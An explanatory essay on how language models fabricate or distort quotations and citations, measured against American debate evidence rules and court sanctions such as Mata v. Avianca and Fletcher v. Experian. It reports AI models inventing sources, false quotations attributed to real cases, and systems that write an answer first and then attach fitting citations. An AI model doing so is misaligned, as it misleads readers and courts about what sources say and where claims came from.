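# Faithful quotation and citation by language models, judged by debate evidence rules and court sanctions

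## What a quotation and a citation promise the reader

A quotation repeats the words of a source, and a citation shows the reader where to find it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write many of both, in answers to everyday questions and in briefs that lawyers file in court. Some of these quotations and citations misrepresent the source. A model may cite an article that nobody wrote, or cite a real article for a statement it does not support. People did the same long before computers. In the United States, competitive debate and the courts have rules against it, because debaters argue from quotations they read aloud and judges depend on lawyers' accounts of earlier decisions. Both have definitions of misrepresentation that a reader can also apply to a model's output.

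A writer who puts words in quotation marks and names a source makes five promises: that the source exists, that these are its words, that they mean there what they seem to mean here, that they establish the writer's claim, and that the writer relied on them. A paraphrase with a citation carries all of these except the promise of exact wording. A writer can break any one of them and keep others, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the report of a drug trial contains this passage:

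> The drug did not reduce deaths. It shortened hospital stays by two days, but only in patients under 60.

Neither the drug nor the trial is real.

| Promise | One way to break it | What exposes the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Crediting the passage to a journal article that nobody wrote | A search for the article |
| These are its words | "The drug did reduce deaths." | A word-by-word comparison with the source text |
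| The words mean there what they seem to mean here | "It shortened hospital stays by two days", with the rest of the sentence cut off | The text around the quotation |
| The words establish the claim | Quoting the whole passage to prove that the drug saves hospitals money | A judgment about what the passage is enough to prove |
| The writer relied on them | Taking the finding from a newspaper and citing the trial report unread | A record of what the writer read |

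The checks get harder further down the table. Software can search a catalog and compare two strings of text, but deciding whether a shorter stay proves a saving takes judgment, since the drug might cost more than the hospital bed. A reader can't tell from the page that the writer never opened the trial report, because the citation itself is flawless. Whether the claim is true is a separate question, since the drug may well save hospitals money even though the passage doesn't establish it.

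### The debate card and the legal citation

In American policy debate, two teams argue over a set proposal using units of evidence called cards. According to *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025), a card consists of a direct quotation, often several pages long, with some words highlighted; a full citation; and a "tag", a short statement of the claim that the evidence should support. *Debate Definitions*, the glossary of the debate league NCFCA, also includes the surrounding context, out to a reasonable boundary such as the ends of the paragraph. In a round, the debater reads the tag slowly, then the citation, and then the highlighted words at high speed, covering about three to twelve cards this way, according to *DebateKG* (2023).

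A card for the invented trial might have the tag "The drug gets patients home sooner". Both sentences of the passage would be printed below it, with only "It shortened hospital stays by two days" highlighted. An opponent who reads the card can see which words the debater skipped. In most other formats, readers can't see what was left out. A quotation in an essay shows only the chosen words, and a chatbot's sentence with a number in brackets shows only the claim.

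A card's tag may not summarize its evidence faithfully. Roush and colleagues asked five experienced coaches to rate the accuracy of tags from 1 to 5. Human debaters' tags averaged 4.05, and those by the researchers' own AI system averaged 4.81. The comparison was small, with three arguments from each side in each of three runs. The system also had an easier job than a model writing from scratch, because it drew its quotations from an archive of cards that people had already cut. One such archive, *OpenDebateEvidence* (2024), contains over 3.5 million documents from a site where teams disclose their evidence. A debater may well read out a card that a stranger prepared, which weakens the promise of reliance in debate.

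A citation makes a stronger promise in law. The Bluebook, the standard American manual of legal citation, describes citations as information about the authorities on which writers "rely", and Claremont Colleges Library says they also show careful research. A typical citation is *Estelle v. Gamble*, 429 U.S. 97, 104 (1976). The case begins on page 97 of volume 429 of the Supreme Court's reports, and 104 is the pinpoint, which LibreTexts' *Introduction to Citation* defines as the specific page where the reader can find the proposition. *Bluebook Signals Explained* (Miller, 2026), a handout for law students at Georgetown, notes that every citation needs a pinpoint, except references to general background.

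Lawyers also show how strongly a source supports a statement by putting a word called a signal before the citation. No signal means that the source supports the statement directly. *See* means that the support is clear but needs a small inference, *cf.* means support by analogy, and *contra* means that the source contradicts the statement. For the invented passage, "The drug shortened stays in patients under 60" needs no signal, and "Our 45-year-old client would have gone home earlier on the drug" needs *see*. A claim about a similar drug would need *cf.* and an explanation of the analogy, and "The drug saves lives" could take only *contra*. A bare number in brackets after a chatbot's sentence makes none of these distinctions, and the reader will naturally take it as direct support.

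### Three ways a model comes to cite a source

A model can cite from memory. Training adjusts the model's numerical settings, or parameters, until it predicts text well, but doesn't give it a collection of articles to consult. The model therefore writes a reference as it writes any other sentence, by producing a likely sequence of words, and it may combine a plausible author, title and journal that don't belong together. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) call citing from memory "parametric attribution". They counted 25 approaches that use it and 126 that use outside text.

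The most common alternative is retrieval. A search engine finds relevant passages, the system adds them to the model's prompt with the question, and the model writes its answer. As Schreieder and colleagues point out, this does not produce citations by itself, so developers have to add a mechanism that links sentences to passages. The citations are often coarse, with 43% of the papers citing whole documents, 40% citing paragraphs, and only 12% citing individual sentences.

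Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes a finer mechanism. The system splits a supplied document into sentences, and each citation in the answer includes the cited text and its location, by character or by page. The program extracts that text from the document instead of having the model retype it, so Anthropic guarantees that the pointers are valid. For documents that the user supplies, this ensures that the quoted text exists and is worded correctly. It also helps a little with context. A citation to the second sentence of the invented passage would include the limit to patients under 60, though perhaps not the sentence about deaths. The system doesn't guarantee that the cited sentence establishes the claim.

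Some systems write the answer first and then look for sources that fit. This design makes up 18% of the outside-text approaches in the survey. A citation found this way can pass every check on existence, wording, context and support, but it still misinforms the reader about where the statement came from.

The third way is a pipeline of agents, separate runs of a model that each have their own task. "Deep research" products, which search the web and write long reports, usually work like this. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, describe the common roles: a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the report. Some systems add a specialist. Claude's research product, for example, has a separate agent for citations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint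 for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. Hirsch and colleagues compare the arrangement to a game of telephone. In the invented case, the searcher might note "no effect on deaths; stays two days shorter in under-60s". The researcher shortens this to "stays two days shorter", and the orchestrator, which was never given the trial report, writes "the drug speeds recovery" and cites the trial.

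To find where such errors enter, Hirsch and colleagues checked each agent's sentences against that agent's own inputs. In Nvidia's AI-Q, one of three open systems they examined, agents that pulled snippets from a single document made mistakes in 3.8% of sampled sentences, compared with 70.8% for the researcher agents and 30.9% for the orchestrator. Mistakes were therefore much more common in the steps that combine several sources. They included missing or incomplete citations as well as invented facts, so these percentages are not rates of false statements.

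Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, isolated the effect of hand-offs between agents. They took claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted and passed each one through five agents in a row, telling each agent to summarize it for the next. When the same model did all five steps, 74.7% of the outputs still matched the original claim after the first step and 62.7% after the fifth. In a chain of five different models, the final figure was 31.3%, though more than half of that fall came at a single step, when one particular model took over. When every claim traveled with a record of its source, its evidence and its unsupported status, 97.0% kept their meaning to the end of the same-model chains. The percentages are weak evidence about the strongest current systems, because all five models were small and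 the instruction asked for a "verified" summary without giving the agents anything to verify against, which may have encouraged embellishment. The benefit of keeping the source attached is more likely to hold generally, because an agent that receives only a bare sentence cannot restore what an earlier agent dropped.

Some developers build the link between a passage and its source into their systems. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), every extracted snippet carries an identifier computed from the web address of its source. The identifier shows which document an agent retrieved, but not whether that document supports the agent's sentence. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes the same problem with activity logs, which may record what an agent did but often omit which source supports each claim, and how.

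### Measuring support with a model judge

Someone has to decide whether a source supports a claim, and reading thousands of pairs by hand is slow. Researchers therefore give the task to a model judge, a language model that receives the claim and the source text and returns a verdict. The judge itself then needs checking against people, and the raw rate of agreement flatters it. Suppose that two judges each approve 90% of citations at random. They will agree on 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) without having read a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

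κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the observed rate of agreement and c is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two judges agreed on 91% of cases, kappa would be only 0.5.

Hirsch and colleagues used a small OpenAI model, GPT-5 mini, as their judge and compared it with graduate students on 50 sentences, each assigned one of six labels. The judge chose the students' final label 76% of the time, for a kappa of 0.62. Two students working independently reached 0.71, so the judge came fairly close to human consistency on a task where careful people also disagree. But with only 50 sentences, the 76% has a margin of error of about twelve points either way, and a gap of a few points between two systems scored by such a judge is weak evidence that one is better.

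Agreement between two models is weaker evidence, because both may make the same error. Roush and colleagues had three models decide the winners of 20 simulated debates and reported kappas of 0.75 and 0.89 for the other two models' agreement with the first. These figures need some caution, since one reported win rate, 83%, does not correspond to a whole number of debates out of 20.

### The rule-makers

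The National Speech & Debate Association (NSDA) is the largest debate organization for American middle and high schools. Its *High School Unified Manual* (2026) reports more than 140,000 students and coaches a year and contains its rules of evidence. The college equivalent is the American Forensics Association's *AFA Code of Standards*. The NSDA limits "distortion" to changes in the quoted text, while the AFA also includes quoting out of context and misinterpretation.

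Courts have two main sources of authority over false citations. Under *Rule 11* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a filing to a federal trial court certifies its contents after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The U.S. Supreme Court treated that standard as objective in *Business Guides*, so sincere belief does not excuse a failure to check. Courts also have an inherent power to discipline the people who appear before them. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, sanctioned a lawyer who used AI to draft a brief and did not verify the result. The Texas Lawbook reports that the court listed 16 instances of fabricated quotation and five other serious misrepresentations, and that it relied on its inherent power and a rule on the conduct of lawyers in appeals.

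Libel law also has a test for altered quotations. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court held that changing a speaker's words amounts to falsity only if it materially alters their meaning.

These regimes are useful standards for judging models because their definitions are written down and have been tested by opponents with an interest in the result. A debater can demand to see the original source, and a lawyer can look up the other side's cases. Because proven violations are penalized, the people bound by the rules also have reason to dispute what the rules cover. Several of the definitions apply regardless of who caused the error. The AFA calls evidence fabricated or distorted whether or not the debater who used it was responsible, and settles a charge of distortion by comparing the evidence with the original source. A researcher can make the same comparison for a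 model's output without a theory of what the model intended. Courts take a similar approach when AI has drafted the text. *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) held a government lawyer responsible for the quotations in a brief "regardless of how they came to appear" there, and another court, in a passage that AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* quotes, wrote that lawyers' duties apply "no matter the tools attorneys use".

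The comparison is weaker when it comes to punishment. Debate officials and courts judge people, who take more care because they can lose a round or a license. A model has nothing similar to lose, and in the court cases the judges penalized the lawyer who signed. In debate and litigation, each side is also expected to select the evidence that suits it, and its opponent to supply the rest. Under the NSDA's rules, a debater may highlight the two days saved in hospital and leave the sentence about deaths unread, as long as the card includes it for the other team to find. A patient who asks a chatbot about the drug has no opposing team to point out what the answer omitted.

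## Sources and quotations that do not exist

A debater who doubts a piece of evidence can ask to see where it came from. The National Speech & Debate Association builds its definition of "non-existent evidence" around that request. Under its rule 7.2.B, debaters commit the violation if

1. they can't provide the original source, or a copy of the relevant pages, when an opponent, judge or official asks for it;
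2. they provide the source and it doesn't contain the evidence;
3. they paraphrase without an original source, marked at the relevant lines, that would let someone check the paraphrase; or
4. they have the source but decline to hand it over in time.

In the first and last situations, the source may be real, but the debater still loses the round and faces disqualification from the tournament. Officials may waive the disqualification if the source is found within 20 minutes. The rule predates chatbots. The National Speech & Debate Association's *Debate Evidence Rules* (2015) already began the definition with a debater's inability to provide the source.

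The American Forensics Association defines fabrication by the material itself. Evidence is fabricated if it "is not authentic", whoever invented it. A debater who has lost the only copy of a real article therefore breaks the NSDA's rule without fabricating anything under the AFA's. The reverse can also happen, because the NSDA accepts a published handbook or an online archive of debate files as an "original source". If someone invents a quotation and prints it in a handbook, a debater can produce the handbook page on request, and the quotation is still not authentic. (The NSDA separately holds debaters responsible for the accuracy of everything they read.)

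Suppose a chatbot quotes the hypothetical trial report as stating "The drug halved the risk of death," a sentence the report doesn't contain. Both definitions cover this. If the chatbot instead cites a real article that its user can't find, only the NSDA's definition applies. That standard is sensible for the user, who can't check a claim against a source that nobody can open. A researcher measuring how often models invent sources needs the AFA's definition, and much of the difficulty in measuring invention comes from telling invented material apart from real material that can't be found.

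### From invented cases to invented quotations

Most lawyers first heard of the problem through *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a personal injury suit against an airline in a federal court in New York. Two lawyers had used ChatGPT for research and cited decisions that no court had issued. One of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a volume and page number that led to a different case, and it named a real judge as a member of the panel. When the other side and the court challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted what looked like copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes the line from the ruling that appeals courts have since repeated to other lawyers: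 "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Charlotin's public database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists similar decisions from Brazil and Australia that came before *Mata*.

The copies show that requiring a party to produce a document is not enough. The document has to come from a source the party doesn't control, such as the court's own records or the publisher's website.

The errors had changed by the time of *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, where most of the fabricated quotations were credited to real court decisions. A trial court had ordered a lawyer to pay money for suing without a proper investigation, and a colleague at the same firm wrote the reply brief on appeal. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) reproduces the 16 fabricated quotations in the opinion. Fifteen are credited to nine court decisions, all of which exist, so a lawyer who looked up only the case names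 would have found nothing wrong.

The remaining quotation supposedly came from the opposing side's brief. Four of the five further misstatements concern what real cases decided, and the fifth concerns the record of the case itself. Three items show how the necessary check varies.

| Statement in the reply brief | What the court found | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| "Sanctions must not be used as mere fee-shifting devices", credited to page 397 of *Cooter & Gell v. Hartmarx* | A fabricated quotation from a real Supreme Court case | A search of the opinion for those words |
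| The lender Bridgecrest insists that its records "do not retroactively render the claim frivolous" | A fabricated quotation from the opponent's brief | A search of that brief, which a database of court opinions wouldn't contain |
| *Lewis v. Brown & Root* reversed a sanctions award | *Lewis* affirmed the award | Reading how the case ended, since there are no quoted words to search for |

Elrod writes that the problem now often takes the form of "false quotes or statements of law attributed to real cases", which are harder to recognize than fake cases. The opinion gives no figures for this shift, and the mix of fake cases, false quotations and misstated law isn't new. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* records ten fabricated authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. The shift is still plausible. A model connected to a legal database will usually find real cases, but unless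 the system copies quotations from the text, the model has to write them itself and can get them wrong.

### What the count of court cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in 2025 to find out whether such errors were a real problem. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, and some in which the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed. Each entry lists the errors by kind. In the drug example, a trial that never took place would be "fabricated", an invented sentence from the real report would be a "false quote", and a statement that the real report found fewer deaths would be "misrepresented".

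The database's own page listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). Robert (2026) reported the latest figure, 2,334, on 23 November in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

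New cases seem to be getting rarer. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and thinks the total is small, "all things considered". In February, Elrod had cited the same database as evidence that the problem was getting worse.

The quarterly figures may exaggerate the fall. The database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November, but the quarterly figures imply only about 700 decisions in that time, assuming an even pace within each quarter. Many of the additions were therefore probably older decisions that took months to reach the database, and the counts for the most recent quarters may rise in the same way. A fall could also mean that courts are missing more fabrications. If false quotations from real cases are replacing invented cases, as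 Elrod suggests, an overworked judge is less likely to notice the fabrication.

The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write or how many false citations went unnoticed. It also counts decisions rather than errors, so the 21 items in *Fletcher* add one to the total. American court records are easier to obtain than most, which partly explains why the United States makes up two thirds of the list. A separate British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. Counts can also differ for a single case. For *Mata*, Elrod gives seven invented decisions, while Charlotin's summary has "at least six" next to the tally of ten.

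### Looking a citation up

Anyone can check a citation without knowing how it was written. The first step is to resolve it, which means following its identifier to a document. The identifier may be a volume and page number, a web address or a DOI, the permanent number that publishers assign to an article. The checker then compares the document with the citation, because an invented source can have an identifier that leads to a different document, as *Varghese* did. The second step is to get the full text, and the third is to search it for the quoted words, ignoring differences in spacing, line breaks and the shape of quotation marks. A search can't verify a paraphrase, so someone has to read the passage.

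Free Law Project, the nonprofit that Hicks writes for, has a service that compares American legal citations with more than 18 million in its own collection and flags any it can't find. Hicks says the service doesn't check whether a case supports the point it is cited for.

If a reference has no identifier, the checker has to search for its title, allowing for small differences. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, used a standard similarity score:

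similarity = 2M / T

The score is 2M/T, where M is the number of characters that match, in order, and T is the total number of characters in both titles. They treated a score of 0.90 or more as a possible match and then reviewed each one by hand. Both the review and the restriction to titles matter. For example, "The drug did not reduce deaths." has 31 characters. Without "not" it has 27, all of which match, so the score is 54/58, or 0.93, and a checker that accepted quotations at 0.90 would pass the reversed finding.

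Finding a case's name in a legal database doesn't prove that the case exists. Court orders that list invented cases put the names of those cases into the databases, and a careless researcher could mistake such an entry for a real case. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how the databases represent these invented cases.

### Why a failed lookup does not prove invention

A lookup can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a moved page, a publisher that blocks automated visitors or charges for access, a typo in the citation, or a catalog that doesn't cover that kind of source. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) met most of these problems in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, when they checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. Their first search by title failed for 4.9% of references. They then removed entries that weren't academic works, repaired titles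 that the software had misread and searched again, which lowered the figure to 1.54%. A final search on Google Scholar settled some of the rest.

Zhao and colleagues didn't treat every reference that failed their test as invented. A steady share had already failed before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so they took that share as the normal error rate and counted only the excess. This gives an estimate for science as a whole but doesn't show which papers contain invented references. The method can also miss some, because it accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, and a made-up article can be cited that often too.

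Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to distinguish dead links from invented ones. They classified an address that no longer worked as dead if the archive had a copy and as invented if it did not. The archive is incomplete, so this method misclassifies some real pages as invented. Blocking is a larger problem. In one of their two datasets, between 6.6% and 17.0% of each model's addresses returned the error that websites use to refuse access, mostly from academic publishers. Rao and colleagues did not count these addresses as failures, and when they tried them in a real browser, 99.7% led to live pages. Treating every refusal as an invention would have wrongly labelled thousands of citations as false.

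Checking a citation by hand doesn't always show whether the source exists. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) includes a manual audit of 35 citations that software had left unresolved. Sixteen were invented, four were real, and the auditors couldn't classify the other 15.

These doubtful cases matter most when an institution screens everything it receives. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested citation checkers on a mix of real and deliberately corrupted references. Looking up only the DOI caught 21.8% of the corrupted references and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the real ones. Language models caught more, but they wrongly flagged between 5.0% and 70.2% of the real ones. Letting a model search databases made it flag more references, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing.

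Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of the bad references in this test and wrongly flagged 15.4% of the good ones. If a preprint server used it, most flags would be wrong, because few references there are invented. Zhao and colleagues put the share of invented references on one large server at 0.39%. At that rate, 39 of 10,000 references would be invented, and the model would catch about 35 of them. It would also flag about 1,534 of the 9,961 real ones, so only one flag in 44 would be correct. The best system in the comparison searched databases with fixed rules first and gave a model only the uncertain entries. Its false-alarm rate was 3.7%, which would still leave more than nine wrong flags for each correct one. Kim and colleagues developed its rules together with the test, so it may do worse elsewhere. The machine learning conference ICLR has already rejected papers over confirmed invented references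 after an automated screening, and it also reported many false alarms.

The definition also affects the results. Kim and colleagues included some real papers cited with a wrong detail, such as the wrong conference, and found that the ranking of the checkers depends on whether such errors count. In the AFA's terms, these papers are authentic even if the citation is careless.

### How often models invent references

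Models working from memory still often invent references. Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models, without web search, to supply it. They counted an answer as fabricated if its title matched nothing in four large indexes. Overall, 55.4% of the answers were fabricated, but that average includes many small and old models. The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their answers. The task may have been harder than ordinary use because 50 of the removed references were themselves fabrications in the published papers, though a model could still have named a real article on the subject.

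Some models avoid inventing references by declining to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the requests, and when it answered, 21.3% of its references were invented. Declining is arguably right for a model that can't look anything up, but only two of the 26 models did so more than 3% of the time. Among the models that rarely declined, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate, 13.0%. Ministral 3B, a very small model, had the highest rate of all, 98.4%.

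References to real articles often contained invented details. When a model named a real article with a working identifier, it gave the correct journal 97.1% of the time but the correct author list only 51.7% of the time. Typically it got the first author right and made up the others. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score for fully correct references, at 54.6%.

Another test of ten models, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), found rates of invented references from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. The older and newer studies used different tasks, so comparing their rates doesn't show whether models have become better or worse. Walters and Wilder collected references on 42 broad topics, for which a model can choose famous papers, whereas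 Topaz and colleagues wanted a reference for one particular sentence.

Language models invent fewer sources when they can search the web, but they still invent some. Rao and colleagues tested ten search systems, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and found that they invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of the web addresses they cited. Deep research systems invented 10.7% on average and simpler ones 4.8%, but a single Google product accounts for most of that difference. OpenAI's equivalent invented only 3.5%. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing their own links, each model's share of broken links fell below 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the same tool but kept proposing links that had failed its test.

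Having a program copy the reference from a database works better still. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, gave a model vague descriptions of 104 computer science papers and asked for complete references. With web search alone, 28.2% of the references were perfect. Some of the errors were invented details that looked like corrections, such as changing the author Ma'mon Abu Hammad to "Manal Abu Hammad". When the model only had to identify the paper and a program copied the record from a bibliographic database, 82.7% were perfect and none had altered details. In 15.7% of cases the model picked the wrong paper, usually because the description fitted more than one, and the program then copied an accurate reference to that paper.

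Far fewer invented references reach published papers than these tests would suggest. Zhao and colleagues estimate that in August 2025 they made up 0.27% of references in a large archive of biomedical journal articles, and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for working papers in law and the social sciences. Most authors evidently check their references or don't get them from a model. But science produces so many references that even these rates imply about 147,000 invented ones in 2025 across the four collections. Many papers contained only a few, which makes them easy to overlook. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references to journal publication, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

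## Quotations whose words have been changed

A writer can misquote a real source by changing one word. If a trial report states "The drug did not reduce deaths" and a chatbot quotes it as "The drug did reduce deaths," a reader can still find the report, but the quotation reverses its finding. Most changes to a quotation do less damage than this. Debate organizations, judges and people who write checking software disagree about which changes matter.

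### Omissions and additions in debate

The National Speech & Debate Association's rule 7.2.A defines distortion as adding or deleting words in a way that significantly alters the author's conclusion, for example by deleting "not". A debater who reads out the altered sentence above loses the round and faces disqualification from the tournament.

The rule is stricter about additions. Adding words without brackets counts as distortion whatever their effect, so adding "new" to produce "The new drug did not reduce deaths" is a violation even though the finding is unchanged. Putting "new" in brackets would make the quotation acceptable. Brackets would not make "two [hundred] days" acceptable, because that addition changes the conclusion.

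A separate rule, 7.1.E in the NSDA's 2025–2026 manual, bans ellipses inside a quotation unless they appear in the original document. Debaters may skip words when reading aloud, but those words must stay on the card. The ban applies even to harmless cuts. If a card reads "It shortened hospital stays … in patients under 60", the debater would still lose the round even though the quotation represents the finding fairly. "The drug did … reduce deaths" breaks both rules because the ellipsis replaces "not" and reverses the meaning.

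College debate has no such ban. The American Forensics Association (AFA) presumes that evidence is ethical if it has a complete source, no internal omissions and no unmarked additions, and if the text immediately before and after doesn't directly contradict it. An omission removes the presumption, but the quotation counts as distorted only if comparing it with the original shows a real problem, such as the loss of "salient information". Both the AFA and the NSDA list unmarked additions as distortions.

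The high school rule would suit chatbots well. If a chatbot shows the whole sentence with the relevant words highlighted, readers can see what the answer left out, whereas with an ellipsis they have to open the source.

### Omissions in legal writing

Lawyers often cut quotations, and by convention they mark each change. Dots stand for missing words, brackets enclose altered ones, and notes such as "citations omitted" or "emphasis added" cover other changes. Even a change in capitalization gets a mark. In *Precision Specialty Metals, Inc. v. United States of America*, Judge Wallach (2000) quoted a sentence that began with "Although" and wrote the word as "[a]lthough", because it now stood in the middle of Wallach's own sentence.

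Brackets, dots, inner quotation marks and inner citations pile up when one court quotes another that was quoting a third. In a 2017 article, *Cleaning Up Quotations*, the lawyer Jack Metzler proposed that writers drop these leftovers and put "(cleaned up)" after the citation. A writer who uses the label also promises that nothing of substance has changed. Justice Clarence Thomas used it in a 2021 Supreme Court opinion, *Brownback v. King*. Critics object that readers can no longer see where the changes are and have to trust the writer's view of what was substantive. This is a real problem on paper, but a smaller one when the earlier opinion is online, because a program can then compare the two texts and show a deleted "not", whatever label the writer used.

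The *Precision* case shows how much a lawyer can change by leaving words out. A steel company was suing the US government in the Court of International Trade over customs duty refunds. The government's response to a motion was due on May 5, 2000. The evening before, its lawyer asked for 30 more days. The court refused on May 10 and ordered the government to respond "forthwith". The response arrived twelve days later, and the court struck it out as late. The lawyer then asked the court to reconsider, arguing that "forthwith" had no uniform definition and that the filing had complied with the order.

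The motion quoted two judicial opinions to support this. The Federal Circuit's *Precision Specialty Metals, Inc. v. U.S.* (2003) lists what the motion left out of the quotations.

The first was *City of New York v. McAllister Bros.*, in which an appeals court defined "forthwith" as at once, or as soon as a reasonable effort would allow. The lawyer, who was defending a delay of twelve days, quoted that definition but left out the next sentence, which weakened that defense. In it, the court cited the Supreme Court's statement in *Dickerman v. Northern Trust* (1900) that, in matters of court procedure, judges usually took the word to mean "within twenty-four hours", and that some courts had a rule defining it that way.

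The second was Justice Thomas's dissent in *Henderson v. United States* (1996), which states that "we have never undertaken to define 'forthwith' as it is used in the SAA". The motion left out the last seven words, which limit the statement to the SAA, a statute on maritime lawsuits. The omission made Thomas appear to say that the Court had never defined "forthwith" at all, which *Dickerman* contradicts. The lawyer also dropped Thomas's citation to *Dickerman* and bolded part of the quotation without noting that the emphasis was added.

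Wallach ordered the lawyer to show cause why the court should not hold her in contempt. After hearing her explanation, the judge declined to find bad faith but held that she had violated the trade court's Rule 11, and formally reprimanded her for signing a brief that "omitted directly relevant language from what was represented as precedential authority". The Federal Circuit upheld the reprimand. The government did not need the quotations, because Wallach agreed to consider the company's motion on its merits and still denied it.

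A word-by-word comparison would catch the seven words missing from *Henderson*, but it would show no error in the sentence from *McAllister*, because the problem was in the sentence that followed.

The same appeals court dealt with another altered quotation in 2015, in *ClearCorrect v. ITC*. According to Above the Law's *Judge Loses Patience With Government's Sloppy Work* (2015), the International Trade Commission had misquoted a Senate report in a way that appeared to support its position that electronic transmissions count as "articles" under a trade statute. Chief Judge Sharon Prost, who criticized the commission, had also been on the panel in *Precision*. In both cases the altered wording helped the writer's argument, so a reader with little time should first check the quotations an argument most depends on.

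### When a changed quotation becomes false

*Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* deals directly with how much change is too much. The journalist Janet Malcolm had written a long article about Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst who had lost a job at the Sigmund Freud Archives, and had put many of Masson's remarks in quotation marks. Masson sued for libel. The dispute came down to six passages that did not match anything in more than 40 hours of taped interviews. Malcolm replied that some conversations had not been taped and that she had typed up notes of them, which Masson denied. The lower courts had ended the case before trial, so the U.S. Supreme Court had to assume that Masson was right wherever the tapes didn't show otherwise. (A jury found for Malcolm in 1994.)

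Because Masson was a public figure, he had to prove that Malcolm knew the quotations were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. The Court therefore had to decide what makes a quotation false.

Masson proposed that any knowing change beyond correcting grammar or syntax should count as a falsehood. The Court rejected this rule, largely because of how reporters work. Some reconstruct a conversation from notes, and even those with a tape have to add punctuation and edit rambling remarks for readability. The justices also saw no workable way to distinguish tidying up from other changes except by what the statement conveys to a reasonable reader. Finally, libel law exists to compensate people for damage to their reputations, and a change that leaves the meaning alone doesn't cause such damage.

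The lower court had gone too far the other way by protecting any altered quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker had said. The Supreme Court had accepted this standard for writers who describe an ambiguous source in their own words. But readers take quotation marks to mean that they are reading what the speaker said, not the writer's interpretation of it. If any rational interpretation could go inside them, journalists could attribute to people words they never said, and readers couldn't tell those words from real quotations.

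The Court settled on a test between these two. A deliberate alteration counts as a knowing falsehood only if it "results in a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". That meaning includes what the choice of words suggests about the speaker. A boast falsely attributed to someone can make them look arrogant whether or not its content is true.

The justices then compared the six passages with the tapes.

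| In the article | On the tape | The Court's view |
|---|---|---|
| Masson was "like an intellectual gigolo" to two senior colleagues | He was "much too junior" for important analysts to be seen with | A jury could find a material difference |
| Freud's house would have become "a place of sex, women, fun" | Freud's library was "priceless"; in another part of the interview, he planned "great parties" at the house | A closer question, but not clearly the same meaning |
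| He chose his middle name because "it sounded better" | He "just liked it" | Not material |
| Of a rude remark in a lecture, "I don't know why I put it in" | "I really believe it" | Material |
| Analysts would call him "the greatest analyst who ever lived" | "Analysis stands or falls with me now", but nothing with the same substance or tone | Material |
| Asked to keep quiet because it was "the honorable thing to do", he was "the wrong man" | He was also told that silence would "save face" and might win him his job back | Material |

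In the last passage, the article changed the meaning mainly by cutting the less noble reasons for keeping quiet, without an ellipsis, which made Masson seem to reject honor itself. The quotation about his middle name kept hardly a word of his explanation but preserved the gist.

Judge Alex Kozinski, dissenting in the lower court, argued that a deliberate or reckless alteration was enough to prove the necessary state of mind if the passage was presented as verbatim, contained material inaccuracies and was defamatory. The Supreme Court agreed with his reading of "intellectual gigolo" as suggesting someone who gives up intellectual integrity for gain.

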